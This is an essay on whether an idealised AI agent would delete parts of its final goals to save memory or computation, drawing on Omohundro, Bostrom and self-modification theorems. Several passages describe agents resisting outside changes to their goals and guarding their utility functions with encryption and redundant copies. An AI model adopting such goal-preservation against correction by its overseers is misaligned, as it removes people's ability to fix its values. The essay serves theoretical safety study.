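# Simplifying complex final goals to save memory and computation

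## The argument that an agent might trim its own goals

Goal simplification is the deletion or merging of parts of a final goal, so that an agent stops valuing something it valued before. The idea comes from the theory of advanced artificial agents, as an exception to the rule that almost any intelligent agent has reason to protect its goals from change. Goals take memory to store and computation to apply, so an agent short of either might do better, by its own standards, without the parts of its goals that it never expects to need. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), each gave the exception no more than a few sentences.

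### Goals, utility functions and limited agents

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility depends only on winning as many games as possible against good players. Winning is the robot's final goal. It would also seek computing power for its search algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, but these are instrumental goals, and it would have no use for them if they stopped helping it win.

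Most agents face trade-offs. Suppose the robot's owners want it to play checkers as well. It then has to decide how many hours to give to each game, and for that it needs a common scale. A utility function supplies one: it is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. When the agent does not know which outcome will follow, it weights each number by its probability and adds up the results:

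EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and EU(a) is that action's expected utility. If an hour spent on a new opening is equally likely to yield ten extra wins or none, its expected value is five wins, so the robot should prefer it to an hour of practice that reliably yields three.

An agent can free memory by deleting a clause of its goals only if it stores those goals as clauses. To argue that a real agent would have a utility function, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 conference presentation, appealed to the expected utility theorem, a result in economics that goes back to John von Neumann. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago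 to Memphis will travel in circles and end up no better off. But the theorem shows only that a rational agent behaves as if it had a utility function, not that it stores one. Omohundro therefore added that, although designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, a system that expects to rewrite its own code has reason to set them out explicitly, because a later rewrite could otherwise lose them.

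Real agents also have limited memory, computing power and time. Omohundro accepted that fully calculating expected utility usually takes too much computation, and he expected real systems to approximate it and to use their computation where it matters most. In the later essay he added the resource balance principle, which is that an agent should move resources between its subsystems until one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. He applied the principle to memories, sense organs and the effort put into mathematical theorems. He did not apply it to the utility function, but a utility function also takes up memory that could be used for something else.

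Bostrom made a related observation while defending the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He acknowledged that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, since these would require a lot of memory. An agent may not count as having a motivation unless its decision processes can use it, which takes processing power.

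### Why an agent would normally keep its goals

Omohundro argued that the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games and win 60 per cent of them, for 6,000 chess wins. If it valued both games equally, it would split its time and win 3,000 games of each. The altered robot would score this future at 6,000 and see no loss. But the present robot makes the decision using its present utility function, which gives checkers no weight, so it would score the same future at 3,000, a loss of half the value.

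Bostrom used the term goal-content integrity for the instrumental reason most agents have to keep their present final goals unchanged. He thought this reason was in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. A software agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears if another with the same goals survives, but a change of goals can do far more damage. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist rewrites its utility function, after which it stops collecting books and starts burning them. He expected systems to guard against such changes by storing their utility functions in several places and using error correction and encryption. The copies and error-correcting codes also take up storage, so protecting a goal increases the storage needed to keep it.

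The argument holds only if the agent can foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. An agent that judged by the goals it would have afterwards could swap a hard goal for an easy one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the original arguments about instrumental goals as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to model them formally.

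*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raised a more basic objection and rejected the chess example outright. It argued that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it, so no amount of extra computing power could lead the program from chess moves to self-defence. This is true of an ordinary chess engine, whose only actions are legal moves. But the robot in the example is an idealised agent that has a model of the world, including its own hardware and code, and chooses among actions in that world. The chess goal keeps the illustration simple. Anyone who thinks that no such agent could exist can set goal simplification aside too, since a program with no representation of its own utility function cannot consider deleting part of it.

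People hold to their goals less strictly than the idealised robot does. Bostrom pointed out that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Some even choose to change their values. A person deciding to have a child, for example, may not yet value the child for its own sake but expect to do so later.

### The exception for costly goals

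In his talk, Omohundro named three circumstances in which an agent would want to alter its utility function, and traced all three to the function's physical form. First, an agent can have preferences about the stored function itself. He described a deliberately perverse agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero, and which can do well only by overwriting the function. Second, other agents may be able to read the function. An agent could then deter attack by adding a term that values retribution and letting its opponents see it, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. Third, the function takes up storage space, so an agent might want to simplify it.

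Suppose the chess robot has a longer utility function, with one part for chess and another for a variant of checkers that nobody has played for a century. The checkers part includes the variant's full rules and a detailed account of what makes a game of it worth playing, which take up memory that could hold chess openings. If the robot is confident that it will never meet an opponent for the old game, it can erase the checkers part, fill the space with openings and win more at chess. The case is an exception to goal-content integrity because the robot expects to do better by its present utility function, which still values both games. It would be removing checkers to pursue what it now values, the same kind of reason it would have to resist an outsider who tried to add checkers to its goals.

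Omohundro said that deleting part of a utility function might be worthwhile, but only if storing the function takes up a substantial share of the agent's resources and the agent is sure that the part is very unlikely to be needed. He called deletion very risky, because a change in outside circumstances can make a seemingly improbable event much more likely. The old checkers variant, for example, might come back into fashion. He also thought the situation was unlikely to arise in practice, because utility functions will usually need only a small part of a system's resources.

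The warning about risk concerns the agent's forecast, so it applies however large the utility function is. The remark about size concerns what the agent gains by deleting, and it would not apply to an agent with a very large utility function or very little memory. Omohundro gave no figures for the size of the function or the memory available. The utility functions in his examples can each be stated in a sentence, and it is not obvious that his remark applies to human values, which many writers believe have no short description.

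In the talk, Omohundro said that deletion to save storage was "probably not so likely". Five years later he described the situations in which systems would want to change their utility functions as "rare and artificial". One of his examples was a system so poor that it accepts payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals. That trade doesn't involve storage, but it also depends on scarcity, because an agent with ample resources would have no reason to make it.

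Bostrom listed four factors that can lead an agent to change its own final goals, one of which is the storage and processing that a goal needs. The other three are social signalling (an agent might make honouring agreements a final goal so that partners will trust it), other people's preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent's own preferences about them. He wrote that if part of a utility function needs a lot of storage or processing compared with the chance that applying it will make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to simplify and "may trash" that part. He repeated the point in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He did not estimate how often agents would simplify their goals for this reason.

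Bostrom's version adds processing to Omohundro's point about storage. Storage depends on how many bits the goal occupies, but an agent may also have to work out how each plan scores on each part of the goal, and may have to repeat that work at every decision. A part that fits easily into memory can still take a lot of computation to apply. Bostrom also changed the condition. Omohundro required the utility function to be large relative to the agent's resources, while Bostrom compared the resources used with the probability of the situation arising, which leaves out how much is at stake if it does.

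An agent can use part of its goal without that part making a difference to its decisions. Suppose the robot also values the survival of a medieval chess set in a distant museum, and nothing it can do affects the museum. If it checks every plan against this value, every plan gets the same score, so the value never changes its choice. This is an idle part of the goal, one that the agent does not expect to change any future decision. Only the wording about making a difference covers it, because the agent does use it. A goal can therefore waste the most computation on things the agent cannot influence.

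The reasoning resembles what Bostrom wrote about knowledge in the same paper. In standard models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between the expected value of the best decisions made with it and that of the best decisions made without it. Information that will never affect a decision has no value, and if storing it uses resources, the agent is better off without it. His example was the sea squirt, which swims about as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The parallel with goals is incomplete because an agent that discards a fact and later needs it still has a goal that gives it reason to relearn the fact. If it discards part of a final goal, it also loses the reason that part gave it to restore what was discarded.

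### What counts as goal simplification

An agent that appears to give up a final goal is often doing something else, most commonly revising an instrumental goal. Bostrom restricted goal-content integrity to final goals for this reason, and noted that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the chess robot finds that books no longer improve its play, it will stop buying them, but its final goals will stay the same.

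A working approximation is a stand-in for the final goal that takes little computation to use. An agent can rely on it for everyday decisions while keeping the full goal to correct it. Chess programs, for example, cannot look ahead to the end of most games, so they score positions by rough measures such as the value of the pieces left on the board. A program will still give up its queen if its search finds a forced checkmate that requires it, because its goal is to win rather than to keep pieces. Delegation can work in much the same way. Omohundro described a chess robot that needs to do a great deal of sorting and builds a helper whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. The robot's own goal is still to win at chess, and it has to design the helper's goal carefully enough that the helper's work serves that end.

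An agent that simplifies its final goal no longer has the full version to correct the simplified one against. The difference may not show for years, because a robot that has erased the old checkers variant from its utility function will behave just like one that merely leaves it out of daily planning, as long as nobody wants to play. When someone does, the robot that kept its full goal can return to it and play. The other may understand the invitation but will see no value in accepting.

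Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom developed this exception much further. They left open when deleting a goal would benefit the agent, given both the risk and the stakes. They also left open how much of an advanced AI's memory and computation it would take to store and apply a complex goal, and what would be lost if the goals were human values.

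## When deleting part of a goal pays

Bostrom's condition for simplifying a goal depends on how much memory and computation a part of the goal uses and how likely that part is to matter, but not on how much is at stake. Suppose the chess robot stores two clauses of equal length, each with one chance in a thousand of mattering. One makes it prefer wooden boards to plastic ones at a rare kind of exhibition. The other makes it give weight to the spectators' lives if the tournament hall catches fire. Under Bostrom's condition, the robot has as much reason to delete the second clause as the first.

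The comparison also mixes units. An agent can't weigh memory use in bytes or computation time in seconds against a probability until it converts them to a common measure of what it values, most naturally expected utility.

### Weighing the saving against the loss

Let c be the resources that the agent would free by deleting the part, and let λ be the expected utility it would get from one more unit of resources. The saving is then worth λc. On the other side, let p be the probability that the part would change a decision at some point in the rest of the agent's life, and let L be the loss if the part is missing when that happens. The expected loss is pL, so the agent should delete the part only if

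λc > pL

The agent has to judge both sides by its present, full utility function. To find L, it compares what it would do in the relevant situations with and without the part, and scores both results with the full function. If it used the shortened function instead, L would be zero for every part, and the robot would have a reason to delete any part that takes up memory, including chess.

L cannot be negative for an agent that always makes the best choice by its full function, because no other way of choosing can give a better expected result by that function. Bostrom noted that, similarly, information never has negative value in the standard model. He added that the model assumes, among other things, that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. Under that assumption, the only reason to delete part of a goal is to save the memory and computation needed to keep it.

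Deleting part of a goal can save both storage and processing time. Each has its own λ, and the total saving is the sum of each amount multiplied by its λ. Storage must include every backup of the part as well as the original, and processing time must include every future decision in which the agent would have consulted it.

Suppose the robot could use the space taken by its old checkers variant to store chess openings, and so gain the equivalent of two extra wins over its life. Enthusiasts are trying to revive the old game, and the robot gives them a 10 per cent chance of success. If they succeed, a robot that no longer values the game will miss out on play worth 15 chess wins. The expected loss from deletion is 1.5 wins and the gain is 2, so deletion passes the test.

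But deleting the part now may still be the wrong choice, because the robot could delete it later. Suppose the robot has fifty years of service left and will learn within a year whether the revival has succeeded. By waiting, it loses one fiftieth of the saving, which leaves 1.96 wins. In the nine cases out of ten where the revival fails, it can then delete the part at no risk. The expected gain from waiting is therefore about 1.76 wins, more than three times the expected gain from deleting at once. So the condition is necessary but not sufficient. An agent that expects to learn more about p should often keep a part that already meets the condition, since it cannot undo a deletion.

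### What a freed byte is worth

The value of λ comes from Omohundro's resource balance principle, that the last unit of resources should do equal good in every use. Suppose another megabyte of openings would bring the robot three wins and another megabyte of endgame positions would bring five. The robot should then move memory from openings to endgames. As it does, each further megabyte of endgames adds fewer wins and each megabyte taken from openings loses more, until both are worth, say, four wins. λ is then four wins per megabyte, and the robot can value any memory it might free without first deciding how to use it.

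Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improving systems would allocate physical and computational resources by one universal principle. The abstract of his Stanford talk *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* calls this the "Resource Balance Principle".

The principle also applies to the utility function, except that the robot often has to keep or delete a part whole. It can give openings a little more or less memory, but half of the rules of checkers may be useless. For such a part, it can divide the expected loss from deletion, pL, by the part's size, c. If the result is less than λ, the part adds less value per byte than other uses of memory and is a candidate for deletion. If the part is large, λc somewhat overstates the value of the freed memory, because each freed byte adds less than the one before.

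In an invented example, part of an agent's goal takes up 10⁹ bytes (one gigabyte), and a 1 per cent increase in storage raises the agent's expected utility by 0.1 per cent, measured from a zero point such as the result of doing nothing. If the agent has 10¹⁵ bytes in all, the part takes up a millionth of its storage, and freeing that space raises expected utility by a tenth of that fraction, or 10⁻⁷. Deletion can therefore be worthwhile only if p multiplied by the share of the agent's utility at risk is below about 10⁻⁷. If the agent has only 10¹⁰ bytes, the part takes up a tenth of its storage, and the limit rises to about 10⁻².

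| Probability p | Share of utility at risk | Product | Agent with 10¹⁵ bytes | Agent with 10¹⁰ bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ | Deletion can pay | Deletion can pay |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | Keep | Deletion can pay |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻² | Keep | Keep |

The first two rows have the same resource use and the same probability, so Bostrom's comparison gives the same result for both. For the larger agent, the stakes determine whether deletion is worthwhile. The smaller agent can gain from deletion in both cases, although in the second it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a tenth of everything it values. Omohundro's remark that deletion would rarely be worthwhile fits the larger agent better. Which agent is closer to a real system depends on how large real systems' goals are and how much memory they have.

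The limits also depend on the assumed value of extra storage. If a 1 per cent rise in storage raised utility by 1 per cent, both limits would be ten times higher. In direct contests, a little more memory can be worth even more. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, described software experiments with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each program learned to predict its opponent with a lookup table. The two tables started at the same length, and each program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other could never recover. In such a game, a few extra entries at the start could decide the final outcome, so λ can be high even for an agent with plenty of memory.

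### A similar rule for attention

In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), the economist Xavier Gabaix models how many factors a person should take into account, which is a closely related choice. The person in his model could consider more than 10,000 factors, from changes in their own wealth to demographic trends in China and new discoveries of copper, but ignores most of them because thinking about each one takes effort.

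In the simplest version, the best action is the sum of the terms bᵢxᵢ. Here xᵢ is how far factor i is from its usual value, and bᵢ is how much a change in that factor should shift the action. The loss from a mistake is half the square of the gap between the action taken and the best one. The agent chooses a level of attention mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each factor and acts as if the factor's value were mᵢxᵢ. If σᵢ is the typical size of xᵢ, κ is the cost of full attention and the factors are uncorrelated, the best level of attention is

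mᵢ = 1 − κ / (bᵢ²σᵢ²), or 0 if that is negative

The agent leaves out every factor whose typical effect on the best action is smaller than the square root of κ. If κ is 0.01, the cut-off is 0.1. A factor that typically shifts the best action by 0.5 then gets attention of 0.96, and one that shifts it by 0.05 gets none.

The closest match to deletion is a variant in which any attention to a factor has a fixed cost κ. The agent then attends to each factor fully or not at all, and ignores it when κ exceeds ½bᵢ²σᵢ², the expected loss from leaving it out. Here κ corresponds to λc, and the expected loss corresponds to pL. Gabaix preferred the smoother version because fixed costs quickly make the problem too hard to solve. With n factors there are 2ⁿ possible selections, which is more than a billion for 30 factors. The same difficulty arises for goals if the loss from deleting one part depends on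 which others remain, since the agent would have to compare whole sets of parts.

*Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) applies Gabaix's framework to shoppers who give prices only partial attention. A shopper should give more attention to a product's price when the price varies more, when the product takes up a larger share of spending, and when demand responds more strongly to price. A volatile price makes a shopper who relies on the usual price more likely to be wrong, much as a high p does for a missing part of a goal. The other two factors increase the loss from that error, as a high L does.

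Gabaix's agent simplifies its picture of the world but not its goals. It uses the simplified picture to choose an action, but Gabaix uses the agent's unchanged utility function and the true values of all the factors to calculate the utility it actually gets. An investor who ignores interest rates in Hungary still cares about his wealth as much as before, and if those rates start to swing widely, the same rule will lead him to pay attention to them. The model also replaces an ignored factor with a default, typically its average, which is often a fair guess. An agent that deletes part of its goal gives that part a weight of zero, which is neither an average nor a best guess by its present values. Unlike the investor, it will not return to the ignored part when conditions change.

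### Why the probability is easy to underestimate

Because deletion is permanent, p has to be the probability that the situation arises at any point in the rest of the agent's life. If a situation has a one in a thousand chance of arising each year, the chance that it arises at least once in a century is nearly one in ten. An agent with a century left that planned a year at a time and used the yearly figure would understate p almost a hundredfold.

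An agent also can't learn much from never having needed the part. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its chance per trial at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent has made n decisions without needing the part and expects to make N more, p could therefore be as high as about 3N/n. Where nearly all of its utility is at risk, the larger agent in the illustration needs p to be below 10⁻⁷. To establish that from disuse alone, it would need to have made 30 million times as many decisions as it has left to make. The smaller agent would need to have made 300 times as many.

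Even a record of that length would be good evidence only if conditions stayed the same, and Omohundro warned that they might not. The agent can also change its own circumstances. A robot that uses the freed memory to become a stronger player may be invited to tournaments in new countries, among people it has never met, where clauses it has never used begin to matter.

A prohibition is especially easy to mistake for a part of the goal that has no effect. Suppose the robot's utility function heavily penalizes stealing. The robot has never come close to stealing, so a log of its decisions might contain no case in which the penalty appeared to matter. But without the penalty, it might have stolen chess books every week. The value of p depends on whether the robot would have chosen differently without the clause, and by that standard the prohibition may have changed thousands of decisions. An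 agent that counts only the times it notices a temptation and resists it will miss most of these decisions, particularly if its planner discards forbidden plans early.

Some goals also work by affecting how others behave. Omohundro, for example, thought an agent might add a retribution term to its utility function as a deterrent. If the term deters every attack, the agent never has to retaliate. But if it then deleted the term to save storage, it would remove what had prevented the attacks, and opponents who could still read its utility function would know that the threat was gone.

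If an agent deletes part of its final goal by mistake, experience is unlikely to correct the error. An agent that deletes a passage from its opening book and then loses to that opening can see its error. But if it deletes the value it placed on spectators' lives, a fire that kills them may not count as a loss under its new utility function. If it uses that function to review its past deletions, it will count the memory it saved but none of the value it gave up. Unless it keeps a record of the old function, it may conclude that it has been too cautious and apply a looser standard to the next part it considers deleting.

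### The cost of working out the answer

Estimating p and L takes computation. To estimate L, an agent must imagine situations in which the part matters and apply the part to each, which is the work it hoped to save by deleting the part. To estimate p, it must forecast how often such situations will arise over the rest of its life. The agent can gain at most λc from deleting the part. For the larger agent in the illustration, that is one ten-millionth of its utility, so any analysis that reduces its utility by more than that is a waste. If a rough estimate doesn't show whether to delete the part, the larger agent will usually do better to keep it and stop analyzing.

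The survey passages of *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describe models of bounded rationality by Halpern and Pass and by Alaoui and Penta, in which an agent decides whether to keep reasoning by weighing the expected improvement in its decision against the effort required. But estimating that improvement also takes reasoning. Gabaix kept the calculation manageable by replacing the exact loss from inattention with an approximation that is accurate for small departures from normal conditions. This is reasonable for everyday prices but much less suitable for deciding which parts of a goal to delete, because the parts that look unused are often those that would matter only if conditions were very different.

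λ is hard to estimate because an agent with limited resources would need extra resources to calculate what it would do with them. Hibbard pointed out that in a live situation the environment keeps changing while the agent slowly simulates a faster version of itself. He proposed an agent that learns a model of itself from its history and uses that model to predict the value of having more resources.

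The robot could learn λ from its records of how its results changed the many times it added or removed memory. It has no such record for a situation that has never arisen. An agent may therefore have good evidence about what it would save by deleting part of its goal, but only guesses about what it would lose. If it gives the savings more weight just because it can estimate them more reliably, it will delete too much.

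### The theorem on harmless self-modification

One formal result appears to rule out deletion altogether. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can change its own goals. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use at the next step. The environment then responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes next. The agent adds up the utility of each step, giving less weight to later steps.

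They compared three ways such an agent could evaluate its options. A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it would have by then, so its best move is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the top score. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function but predicts its behaviour as if it had changed nothing, so it is indifferent to any change and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present function but foresees that its future self will act on the new one.

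One example is a chess program that communicates through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because it would predict that its future self would no longer have any reason to win.

The main theorem concerns a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that does as well as possible by its original utility function. After any self-modification, every choice the agent makes is as good by that original function as the choice its first policy would have made. The agent may still change itself, but only in ways that do no harm. Hibbard had proved an earlier version for agents that change only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result also holds when the agent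 breaks ties arbitrarily.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and gives every possible percept a probability above zero. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a modified agent might behave badly in situations it will never bring about. The theorem also requires modification independence, which *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) restates as two conditions: the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such, and a modification has no direct effect on the environment.

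Everitt and colleagues called their version "mainly a technical assumption" and thought it reasonable if the environment cannot react to the agent's internal workings. For goal simplification, the assumption determines the outcome. In the model of a chess game, the probability of each percept depends on the moves played, not on which utility function the robot stores. But in a real game played with a clock, the robot also observes how much time is left. If deleting the checkers part lets the robot decide faster, the clock will show more time after exactly the same moves, so the assumption fails because the deletion has affected the environment directly.

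Freed memory can also help the robot find better moves. The theorem excludes this benefit in a different way, by assuming an agent that already makes the best choice in every situation and so would gain nothing from more openings. Hibbard made the equivalent condition explicit by requiring in his proof that the agent have adequate resources for its calculations, which leaves it no reason to save resources.

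Together, these assumptions set λc to zero, so the condition for deletion becomes 0 > pL, which is never true. If p and L are both above zero, however small, the agent keeps the part. If either is zero, the agent is indifferent between keeping the part and deleting it. The theorem describes the same pattern, so it is consistent with λc > pL in the special case where freed resources are worthless.

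Everitt and colleagues mentioned that some self-modifications could be useful because they save computation, and gave this as a reason not to punish all self-modification. Their example was the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The useful change they described leaves behaviour essentially the same, whereas an agent that deletes a part of its goal that might matter one day accepts some chance of behaving worse in return for the saving.

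Once freed resources have value, a realistic agent can choose to delete part of its goal. It still judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how its successor will act, but it may now accept a small risk to one part of its goal for a larger expected gain elsewhere. The theorem no longer guarantees that later choices will be as good in every situation the agent reaches. They are better on average if the agent has estimated λ, p and L correctly and chooses well. Tětek and colleagues showed that even the original guarantee fails for agents that choose imperfectly.

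## What a complex goal costs to store and to apply

To use the condition λc > pL, an agent needs a figure for c, the resources that part of its goal uses. Nobody has measured the size of human values, but several things of roughly known size suggest a range: the documents in which AI developers describe the values they want in their models, the human genome, the weights of a large AI model and the human brain. They range from about 0.2 megabytes (MB) to perhaps 600 terabytes (TB), three billion times as much. A large data centre could store any of them. The computation needed to apply a goal is harder to dismiss, because an agent may have to repeat it for every plan it considers.

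### Values written down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants in its Claude models in about 195,000 characters. As plain text, that is about 0.2 MB, less than most phone photographs.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The February 2025 edition is 63 pages long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, which at 3,000 characters a page is also about 0.2 MB. OpenAI has revised the text several times since. On 29 October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Even if the new edition were ten times as long, it would take up only about 2 MB.

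These documents can be short because their readers already know so much. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, and they expected Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because it was trained on human text. The word "care" takes up four bytes, but a reader needs to know a great deal about people to act on it. Description length, the number of bits in the shortest specification of something, depends on the language of the specification, so 0.2 MB of English would specify nothing to a system that knew no human language.

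The figure isn't a strict minimum either, because much of the constitution consists of reasons and background that a bare list of values could omit. But the constitution deals with an AI model's conduct and leaves out most of what makes a friendship or a piece of music worth having. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new edition, so the length of the text doesn't show how much of it a model has learned.

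A developer can also shorten such a document without asking the model to care about less. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October edition dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argued that style should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, and that the user's feedback and context show what those preferences are. The model then takes its guidance on style from users instead of the document. But the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that some of the cuts went beyond style. Earlier editions had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and he thought OpenAI was wrong to play these down. Both kinds of cut shorten the document, so someone has to read the passages to tell which cuts changed the values.

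### Genomes, model weights and brains

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 MB. That is more than enough for whatever values people inherit, since the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. But it leaves out the values people learn from their parents, friends and books. DNA also needs a living cell to read it, much as the constitution needs a reader of English.

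The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion of them, and at one byte each they take up 1 TB. Developers of the most capable closed models generally keep their sizes secret. The weights contain the background knowledge that a written constitution relies on, and they can contain the constitution's text too. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions and that it had apparently learned in training. But a model's weights also hold unrelated knowledge, such as French grammar and organic chemistry, so Kimi K2's 1 TB includes much more than a value system.

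Estimates of how much a human brain stores depend on whether one counts what its synapses could hold or what people remember. A brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in a rat's hippocampus, enough to store about 4.7 bits at each synapse. If human synapses are similar, the whole brain could store between 60 and 600 TB. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used experiments on how quickly people take in and forget material to estimate that they retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 MB. Both estimates include a person's memory for faces and vocabulary along with their values.

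A complex goal may contain more information than one brain holds. If an agent gave weight to what each living person wants, and needed 125 MB to describe each of eight billion people, its goal would take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes. People have a lot in common, so a good description would be much shorter, but its length would still grow with the population.

### What it costs to keep a goal

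Nvidia's B200, a chip for large AI models, has roughly 190 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has about 19,000 TB, not counting disks. The table compares the sizes above with that total and gives the monthly price of cloud storage at 2.3 cents per GB, Amazon's longtime list price for its standard service.

| Item | Size | Share of the data centre's fast memory | Cloud storage per month |
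|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | 0.2 MB | 10⁻¹¹ | Less than a thousandth of a cent |
| Human genome | 775 MB | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | About 2 cents |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | $23 |
| Synapses of one brain, high estimate | 600 TB | 3 × 10⁻² | About $14,000 |

For an agent with the whole data centre to itself, these shares imply very small gains from deleting a goal. If a 1 per cent increase in storage raises the agent's expected utility by 0.1 per cent, as in the earlier example, deleting a goal the size of the genome would raise it by about four parts in a billion. Deletion would be worthwhile only if the agent were almost certain never to need any of the goal. These figures support Omohundro, who thought deletion to save storage unlikely. Only the high estimate for the brain gives a gain worth considering, roughly 0.3 per cent of expected utility, but most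 of what a brain stores isn't values.

The physical minimum is far below any of these prices. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer (1961) argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing all 600 TB in the last row would take at least 14 microjoules, which a one-watt lamp uses in 14 microseconds. On real hardware, reading one bit from the memory beside an AI chip takes a few picojoules, about a billion times the minimum for erasing one.

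Landauer's limit also applies to erasing information, not to storing it. An ideal memory could hold a goal indefinitely without using any energy, but an agent that clears part of its goal to reuse the space must use energy to erase it. Real memories need energy because errors occur, and correcting an error erases the wrong value.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, considered how long such corrections could keep a set of values intact. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values without loss. They thought institutions run by AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions lose track of their founders' intentions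 as people die and their successors reinterpret what they left, but a digital institution can copy its values exactly and check the copies against each other.

A simple scheme shows why error correction is so cheap. Suppose a goal is the size of the genome, 6.2 billion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year, independently of the others. Once a year the agent compares its copies and resets each bit to the majority value. With five copies, it loses a bit only if at least three copies of that bit flip in the same year, and its chance of losing any bits in a million years is about 6 per cent. With nine copies, the chance is less than one in a trillion. Going from five copies to nine less than doubles the storage and cuts the risk by a factor of about 80 billion. Nine copies would still cost only 16 cents a month at Amazon's price.

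The scheme fails if the errors are not independent. One fire or one intruder could destroy all nine copies if they were in the same building. Finnveden and colleagues proposed spreading the copies widely, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent agent could interrupt the institution. The agent also has to store its goals separately from the rest of its mind, in something like a file. If its values are mixed in with everything else in weights that change as it learns, they may drift while all nine copies stay perfect. It would then have to compare its behaviour with what the copies prescribe, which takes far more work than comparing bits.

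Some imaginable goals are too large for any memory. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites a physical estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits. A utility function with no pattern would need a separate entry for every outcome. If outcomes differed in just 400 yes-or-no respects, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, and the universe could not hold even one bit for each. Any agent that cares about a world of ordinary complexity must therefore store a rule for calculating values instead of a list of them. The rule may be short, but the agent has to do some computation each time it applies the rule.

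### Why a short goal can be expensive to apply

The work needed to apply a rule has little to do with the rule's length. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes the length of the shortest program that produces a result from the result's computational depth, which is roughly how much work even the most efficient short program has to do to produce it. Chess has a short description but great depth. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has computed the answer. If the chess robot's final goal were to reach positions from which it could force a win, it could store that goal in a few kilobytes but would often be unable to apply it exactly.

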